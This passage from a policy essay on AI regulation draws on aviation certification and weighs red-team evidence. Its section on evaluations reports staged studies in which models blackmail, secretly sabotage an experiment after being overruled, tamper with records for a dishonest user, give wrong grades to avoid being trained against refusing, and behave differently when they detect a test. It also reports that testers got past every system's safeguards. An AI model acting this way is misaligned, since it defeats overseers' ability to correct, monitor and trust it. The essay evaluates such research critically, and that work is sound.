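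xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj considers this claim weak if OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with the law by posting fairly general summaries. SB 53 is safer on this point because it lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. (This also lets them withhold some of the evidence that would show whether the law is working.)

Early AI rules are also more likely to survive legal challenges if they require companies to disclose facts and leave the conclusions to readers. A company that must publish its test results is stating facts about what it did. If it had to warn customers that its product could cause a catastrophe, it could argue that the warning is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A similar dispute over social media has already reached the courts. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reports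 on a challenge to a California law that requires mental health warnings on the platforms.

The free-speech argument can also be used against substantive rules. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that developing an AI model is a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, its first concrete action against a state AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser*. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira (2026), *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The courts may therefore never rule on xAI's claim.

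xAI did get an answer in Minnesota, though not on free speech. It asked a court to suspend a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September 2026 the judge refused, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the company was likely to win on the merits. It has appealed.

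### Can anyone sue before the harm?

Some campaigners have asked the courts to act without waiting for a new rule. According to Nagle (2026) in *Just the Docs*, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported lawyers' doubts about such suits two months earlier.

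The main difficulty in federal court is *standing*. Plaintiffs must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or will suffer one imminently, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court refused to accept a chain of speculative possibilities as proof of imminent injury. A red-team finding that a model could help someone attack a power grid can hardly show that particular plaintiffs are about to lose their electricity. Legislators don't need an injured plaintiff, so they can act on a danger that is spread thinly over the whole population.

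## How is a new kind of aircraft certified without an accident record?

Aviation regulators regularly write binding rules for machines that have never carried a passenger. In the United States, a new airliner needs a *type certificate*, a finding by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer must supply the evidence. Some designs include a feature that the rule writers did not foresee, and the FAA must then decide what would make it safe before anyone has seen it fail in service.

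### Rules for a single design

The FAA issues *special conditions* under section 21.16 of the federal aviation regulations when a "novel or unusual design feature" makes its existing standards inadequate. A special condition is a regulation for one particular aircraft design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?*. Special conditions are meant to provide the same level of safety as the existing standards. The Boeing 787 needed them on fourteen subjects. One set, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), covered the crashworthiness of the carbon-fibre plastic in its fuselage.

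Electric air taxis are hard to fit into this system because they are unusual in many ways. They take off like helicopters, then fly on wings like aeroplanes. In July 2019 the European Union's aviation agency, EASA, published a special condition for the whole class. The FAA at first planned to use its rules for small aeroplanes, changed course in 2022, and now writes separate criteria for each design. Its powered-lift rule of October 2024 created a framework for the new category, but it mostly covers pilot training and aircraft operations and doesn't set design standards.

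No electric air taxi had earned an FAA type certificate by December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), though China certified a small pilotless one, EHang's EH216-S, in October 2023. Companies had promised to start service in the United States in 2023, then in 2024, 2025 and 2026. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that FAA pilots had not yet begun the test flights that count towards a certificate for Joby, a leading developer. Joby expects that stage to take six to eighteen months.

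A federal trial programme lets uncertified electric aircraft fly real missions, and the FAA plans to use what it learns to write further rules. In the first mission, in July 2026, two electric aeroplanes carried a genetically modified pig heart in relay from Virginia to Baltimore. Joby may carry paying passengers under the programme before its aircraft is certified, but only after FAA pilots have started testing it. The programme is similar to the limited early use that Gans recommends for learning about harms, with cargo carried before passengers.

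### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA allows a failure to be more likely if its effects are milder. Under its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. For a catastrophic failure, which would kill many people and normally destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion hours. At that rate, the failure is not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

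Regulators originally derived this target from accident records. Airliners of an earlier generation had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

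So a new aircraft has no accident record of its own, but the standard it must meet comes from decades of other aircraft crashing.

No flight test could show that a design meets the target. Suppose a failure has probability *p* in each hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of flying *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

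(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, an aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one per billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand would need more than three centuries.

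### Building the number from parts

Without an accident record, engineers test the parts and calculate the risk to the whole aircraft. They list every way each part can fail and trace how each failure would affect the aircraft. For each dangerous outcome they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from the outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities when any one of several failures would be enough to cause the outcome, and multiply them when several independent failures must happen together.

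Suppose an aircraft has three flight computers and loses control only if all three fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, the probability is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months of testing, are enough to support the figure for one computer. Without redundancy, the required test would be impossible.

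The calculation assumes that the three computers fail independently. If a fire knocks out all three once in a million hours, the aircraft is about a thousand times more dangerous than the fault tree indicates. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes, and says that a calculation alone generally can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough. It also applies a cruder rule that needs few numbers. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guide, told engineers to assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and to make sure the aircraft survives.

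This method doesn't work well for complex software, because testers can't put it into every possible state. The FAA accepts *development assurance* instead. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the software meets them. They do this more rigorously where an error would be more dangerous.

### The Boeing 787 battery

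In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA it wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The existing battery rules dated mostly from 1965. The FAA had added to them in the late 1970s, but only after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in small aeroplanes. This time it acted before an accident, and its *Special Conditions* (2007) on lithium-ion batteries relied on the experience of other industries, since makers of phones and electric vehicles had already had trouble with overcharging and flammable components.

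The second of the nine conditions required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Engineers call this thermal runaway, in which a hot cell sets off reactions that make it hotter. The pilots' union asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA left the conditions unchanged, replying that it intended them to prevent such fires.

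On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A cell in one of its batteries had short-circuited internally, causing thermal runaway that spread to the battery's other seven cells. Nine days later, a battery failure forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the American 787 fleet.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) compared these events with Boeing's estimate that a cell would vent, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Venting happened twice within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two events so early would have been less than 1 in 10,000. A third event followed within 250,000 hours, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board.

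Boeing based its estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells made by the same supplier, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. The arithmetic may well have been correct. The 787's battery has eight cells, so by the rule of three, about two years of continuous use by all 14,000 industrial cells would support a figure of one in 10 million. But the industrial cells were not used in aircraft, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used or the stresses they would face.

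Boeing's most important assumption was that a short circuit would stay within one cell of the battery and could not start a fire. It based this on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell to cause an internal short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent.

GS Yuasa's test, in which one nail was driven into one battery, could not settle whether thermal runaway would spread between cells. The company ran it at a normal temperature for the battery's compartment, not at the battery's maximum of 70°C. The battery was an early version, and its case lacked the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the test at 70°C, every cell went into thermal runaway. Japanese investigators ran three more tests, and the runaway spread in the two with a grounded case. In a further NTSB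 test, with a grounded case but at a low temperature, it did not spread.

The early rule still correctly identified the danger, more than five years before it appeared. Boeing also built strong protections against overcharging, which it considered the only way a battery could catch fire. Overcharging played no part in the Boston fire, so those protections may have worked. The weakness was in the proof of compliance, because the FAA specified the result it wanted but then approved a Boeing test plan that did not include an internal short circuit.

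By 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the Department of Energy had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway that might spread to other cells, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014). The NTSB urged the FAA to consult independent experts early whenever a manufacturer introduces a new technology, because a design becomes much harder to change later.

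Boeing's eventual fix relied less on predictions. The company improved the battery and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure should contain the fire even if every cell burns, which the special conditions had never required.

### The 737 MAX and the manufacturer's own analysis

The FAA relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide how to test the 787 battery. The NTSB accepts that the FAA must rely on manufacturers to some extent, because they know their new designs best. The law also lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to a manufacturer's engineers, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them.

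The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had new software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing judged that an unwanted activation would be less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The ban on single points of failure applies only where the failure would be catastrophic, so MCAS could depend on one sensor. Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but without the confusing alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off.

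In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

As with the battery, an unrealistic test had supported an optimistic assumption, and the rest followed logically from it. But the MAX case also involved concealment. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA reviewers did not know. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A regulator that depends on the manufacturer's analysis can miss a danger that the manufacturer has overlooked or that someone there has hidden. Outside experts help much more with the first problem than with the second.

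Congress tightened the certification process in December 2020, after the deaths in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In its 2024 guide, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and have time to act on it, and to consider what happens if they don't. Like aircraft manufacturers, frontier AI developers do much of their own safety testing, which creates a similar conflict of interest.

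### Could a regulator set a failure rate for AI?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a numerical target for AI like aviation's. They argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require evidence of safety without saying what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. Their proposal has two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then a statistical test checks whether the system stays within that limit, without access to its internal workings.

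The main example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes a picture of a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, with changes such as glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if no mistake occurred in the sample. The tester repeats this for many pictures and averages the results.

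This method can estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, but its formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow a bell curve. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it came within 1 per cent of the exact answer. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl report that the estimates can be accurate anyway, and cite an estimate of 94.44 per cent reliability where the true figure was 94.61. But that model failed more than 5 per cent of the time, and an estimate accurate to within a fifth of a percentage point can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

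Levy and Perl would hold the braking system to one failure in a billion operating hours. To allow for sampling error they use Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for almost any data but demands very large samples. They note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, though they don't give the result. For a margin of error of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, it is:

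ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion pictures

At a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The braking system is only a proof of concept, and no real one was certified.

Looser targets are more practical. By the rule of three, 3,000 random trials without a failure could support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, which might be useful for a system that sorts job applications. The first stage also has some value alone, because it would force a government to say openly how much risk it accepts. But the approach would not do much about serious accidents, because Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations from their guarantee, and the catastrophes legislators fear most involve one or the other.

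Aircraft engineers arrive at estimates of one in a billion by multiplying the failure rates of parts, but a language model has no parts of this kind. Nobody can point to a component that prevents it from explaining how to make a pathogen, or say how often that component fails. Developers can add separate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring its users. If each safeguard missed one dangerous request in 1,000, a fault tree that treated them as independent would estimate that all three miss the same request one time in a billion. But attackers look for wording that gets past all three, and filters built from similar models may miss the same requests. Because the failures are not independent, multiplying their rates does not give the probability that all three fail.

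Development assurance is also hard to transfer to AI, because it checks software against written requirements. Levy and Perl say that no recorded airliner crash was due to a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard. The 737 MAX crashes fit this claim only in the sense that MCAS followed its specification, which was wrong. Nobody has written a specification that covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

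Even the legal aim of a special condition is hard to copy for AI, because a frontier model has no earlier standard to match. The FAA asks for safety equivalent to its existing standards, which it has corrected over decades using crash investigations and confidential reports from crews.

The more modest lessons from the 787 apply better to AI. An AI regulator could identify a danger using evidence from elsewhere, as the FAA did with phone batteries, and also specify the test for it. It could require testers to repeat each test under the worst realistic conditions, with the same tools and safeguards that the released model will have. It could also ask the developer to assume that the model will misbehave and to show what would contain the damage, though a model whose weights anyone can download can't be contained the way the 787's battery was with a steel box.

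The FAA issued its final nine conditions three years after Boeing's first meeting about the batteries. An AI regulator working at that pace would finish its rules for a model long after the developer had replaced it, so it would have to write rules that apply to any model with a particular dangerous ability.

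## How much do red-team findings and simulated failures prove?

A rule for models with a dangerous ability needs a test that detects the ability, and some reason to think the ability would lead to an accident. A model that writes a blackmail email in a laboratory has not harmed anybody. To get from such a test to a serious accident, one has to accept several claims:

- The model can do the dangerous thing. Exams in biology or hacking test this, and so do trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help.
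- It would do so without being told to. The evidence comes mainly from simulated failures.
- It would do so in real use, outside a scenario that researchers built. Replays of ordinary work and monitoring of real users are the best evidence.
- The safeguards would fail. Red-teamers test this by attacking them.
- Serious harm would follow. Nobody can stage this, so the evidence is forecasts and theory.

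If the danger is a person misusing the model, the intent to cause harm comes from that person. The risk then depends on whether anyone would try and whether they could use the model's help.

The chance of an accident is the chance that the first claim is true, multiplied by the chance of each later claim given the ones before it. Suppose a legislator thinks each of the five is as likely as not. The product is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. A perfect test showing that the model has the ability would raise it to 1 in 16, and no evidence about ability alone could raise it further. (This can be too reassuring, because the claims are connected. A model that is very good at hacking is probably also good at getting past safeguards, so the same finding should raise more than one of the estimates.)

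### Can a model help a novice make a virus?

The most careful tests of ability are in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet and leading models without the usual filters for dangerous content, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

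Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

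The models helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three.

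Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so newer models can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work also requires hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A legislator who saw only the screen-based study would overestimate how close novices are to making a virus.

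The laboratory trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests frontier models and had a researcher on the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. A law that required a full trial for every model would delay releases by months.

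Legislators could not predict the number of attacks from a laboratory result alone, even if it showed a clear benefit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase, which is only the forecasters' judgement, presumably reflects everything else an attacker needs.

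### What would a model do unprompted?

Anthropic's June 2025 experiment, whose scenarios involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, tested how models would behave rather than what they were capable of. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later traced the behaviour of Anthropic's own models mostly to a gap in their training. Nearly all the safety examples had been conversations, whereas the test let the model use tools such as email. The researchers think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

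This makes the result less sinister but not harmless. A model continuing a story can still send a real email if somebody has connected it to a real account.

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) published a new set of simulated failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model working on a fictional AI project objected to an experiment, and the project's leader overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in eight more. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

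In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked a model to tidy up records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. DeepSeek V4 was obeying a dishonest user, so the result is better evidence about misuse than about models acting on their own.

In the best-controlled experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct grade was always "non-compliant". The researchers varied only one sentence, about how the developer would use the grades. When that sentence implied that a correct grade would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade 74 per cent of the time. When it implied the reverse, the model did so 3 per cent of the time. Since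 nothing else had changed, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The setup is also more realistic than a blackmail plot, because developers do use models as graders.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of such research, came from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. It compares studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

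Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in AI research. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did. This was evidence that models could hide their abilities, but equally that they follow instructions.

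In other studies, researchers told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down. The model sometimes kept working, which sounded like a struggle for survival. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would be frightened. They add that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

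These are problems of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. In their example, a high score on a set of 448 difficult science questions supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim that it can reason like a scientist in general. Similarly, the blackmail study supports the claim that many models will blackmail someone in a scenario built to make blackmail attractive, but it doesn't establish that they would do so in an ordinary office.

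Nor do the percentages measure how often a failure would happen in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for scenarios that produced failures, and often adjusted them to particular models. To estimate a natural rate, one must also know how often such a situation arises:

real failures = number of tasks × share of tasks that resemble the scenario × failure rate in the scenario

If one task in 10 million resembles the sabotage scenario, and a model fails 55 per cent of those tasks, it would fail 55 times a day at a billion tasks a day. If only one task in 10 billion resembles the scenario, it would fail about once every 18 days. Researchers have measured the 55 per cent failure rate, but nobody knows what share of tasks resembles the scenario.

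### Is it enough to show that something is possible?

Defenders can reply that these studies are stress tests. If the question is whether a model could ever sabotage its developer's work, one well-documented case is enough to answer it. Car crash tests are also contrived, since engineers deliberately drive a car into a barrier with dummies inside, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss the results.

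Simulated failures can fairly be compared to crash tests, but safety engineers can check crash tests against records of real crashes, and they know roughly how often cars crash. AI researchers have very few records of real failures and know very little about how often they happen. Lynch and colleagues mention one real case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. A case like this makes the simulations more believable, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

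Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They also say that if a tennis player calls a good serve out, you need to see whether it happens repeatedly before you can tell cheating from a mistake. They seem right about the standard of evidence, but a legislator can hold the evidence to a normal standard and still act on a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

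As in the earlier worked example, that decision should depend on how often a harmless model would produce the same result. If a scenario leaves a model almost no alternative, harmless and dangerous models will both fail it, so failing it shouldn't change anyone's view of the model. A control condition helps to estimate how often harmless models fail, which is why the grading experiment is better evidence than the blackmail scenario.

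Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less worrying, because people can tell it what to do. That is reassuring about loss of control but not about misuse, where the danger is that the model does what somebody tells it to do.

### Can anyone repeat the tests?

Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts, so outsiders can check how they classified each run. Much of the evidence that companies use to justify a release is harder to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. A company may report that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, but it almost never publishes the test procedure or explains the threshold.

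Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as their main example. They consider its disclosure the most cooperative currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the AI Security Institute did its own evaluation. Yet Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and independent researchers still can't reproduce the safety findings.

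Because some tests are too dangerous to publish in full, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers publish what they safely can and show the rest to confidential reviewers. If even that is impossible, the researchers could still describe the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The proposal was written for a scientific conference, but a legislature could adopt the same rule for evidence that companies submit.

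### When a clean result is misleading

Tests can also make a dangerous model look safe, most simply because there were too few of them. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
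| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 56 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top row applies to each of the ten models that never secretly sabotaged the experiment. These figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use, which is usually the weaker assumption.

Companies can also read too much into an inconclusive trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, to test whether the company's Beam model helped more than Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly influenced it. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But a trial that small could easily miss a large effect, and comparing two models can't by itself show whether either is more useful than a search engine.

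Testers may also fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem researchers call poor *elicitation*. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have examined it. In the screen-based study, models working alone often beat novices using them. Technical settings can matter too, as when Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 more room to reason before grading and its measured rate of wrong grades rose from 50 to 74 per cent.

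A more troubling possibility is *test awareness*, in which a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently. Software can do this without anything like human cunning. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates of test awareness in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Transformer, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

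Test awareness could distort bad results too. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the rates were similar whether or not it made the remark. But Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it misbehaved because the scenario looked like a test.

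Developers can also train a model on examples too similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues did this on purpose with Claude Sonnet 4, and cut its average failure rate on three staged dilemmas from 22 per cent to about 3 per cent. The training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of tests that didn't resemble the examples. Teaching the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the staged tests and better on the broader ones. If a law named one fixed test, companies would have a strong reason to train for it, and passing would gradually become weaker evidence of safety.

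Testing a model on ordinary work is the nearest equivalent to measuring cars on the road. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as an earlier model. This is much better evidence about everyday behaviour than a staged dilemma, but it provides little evidence about attackers, who don't send ordinary tasks. To find out whether safeguards stop attackers, testers have to attack them directly. By late 2025 the AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

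### Could "cannot rule it out" become a legal standard?

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for the release of Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them. The company's policy requires these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

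Anthropic had some evidence from weapons-related tests, on which Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, and from outside testers, some of whom found it different in kind from any model they had tried. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a company trial in which Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary protections, improved them 1.70-fold.

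The stricter protections included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. It also wanted practice with them before they became essential. That seems sensible, since METR notes that such filters probably take months to develop.

Anthropic acted on doubt about whether its model was dangerous, so its policy in effect put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) instead states that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that the company strengthened the model's protections in response.

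The standard is a voluntary policy, so the company can weaken it if it wants to. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of protection before it reached this one, but released Opus 4 without publicly doing so. The company replied that it had since revised the policy. Other companies are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve developers, and none scored even 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depend on vague words such as "severe".

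A law would have to be more exact, because nobody can rule out every danger. It would need to specify the danger, the size of effect that matters, and the confidence required. For example, it could demand extra safeguards unless the developer shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model less than doubles novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks. The mid-2025 models would have failed this test because, although the best estimate of their effect was 1.4-fold, the range reached 2.6-fold. They would have passed if the limit had been threefold.

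Such a rule would also give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, as chemical companies do. An inconclusive trial of 20 people helps the developer if the state must prove that a model is dangerous, but it is useless to a developer that must rule the danger out.

An American agency that must find a significant risk probably could not act on doubt alone, so Congress would have to pass a statute allowing it to. In Europe, the concern would still need some scientific basis. Anthropic's test results would probably have provided one, but merely saying that nobody can be sure would not.

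The standard is easiest to defend when it triggers a measure that is reversible and not very burdensome. Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate questions, but customers could still use the model, and the company could switch the filters off. The same doubt is a much weaker reason to forbid a release. But for models with downloadable weights, a duty to add safeguards that users can't remove could amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

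## What do near-misses show about accidents that have not happened?

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. The crew reported the incident and United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on December 1, the pilots of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. They thought the controller's clearance allowed them to go down to 1,800 feet, which was too low to clear the ridge safely. All 92 people on board died.

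In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading instrument made the operators think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, and asked for new instructions for operators. The company had not sent the instructions by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake at 97 per cent power and left the valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

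Both warnings were near-misses. Near-misses have one clear advantage over staged tests, because they show that the failure can happen outside a laboratory. But someone still has to pass the warning on and judge how close the accident was.

### Two systems for collecting warnings

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA's analysts can phone the person who filed a report to ask for details. They then remove the names and add the report to a public database.

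The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation another way, it still waives the fine or suspension if the person broke the rule unintentionally, had a clean record for the previous five years and reported to NASA within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report quickly, before they know whether anyone else noticed the violation.

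The system is good at finding hazards, such as a confusing chart or two airports with similar runways. It can't measure how common they are, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

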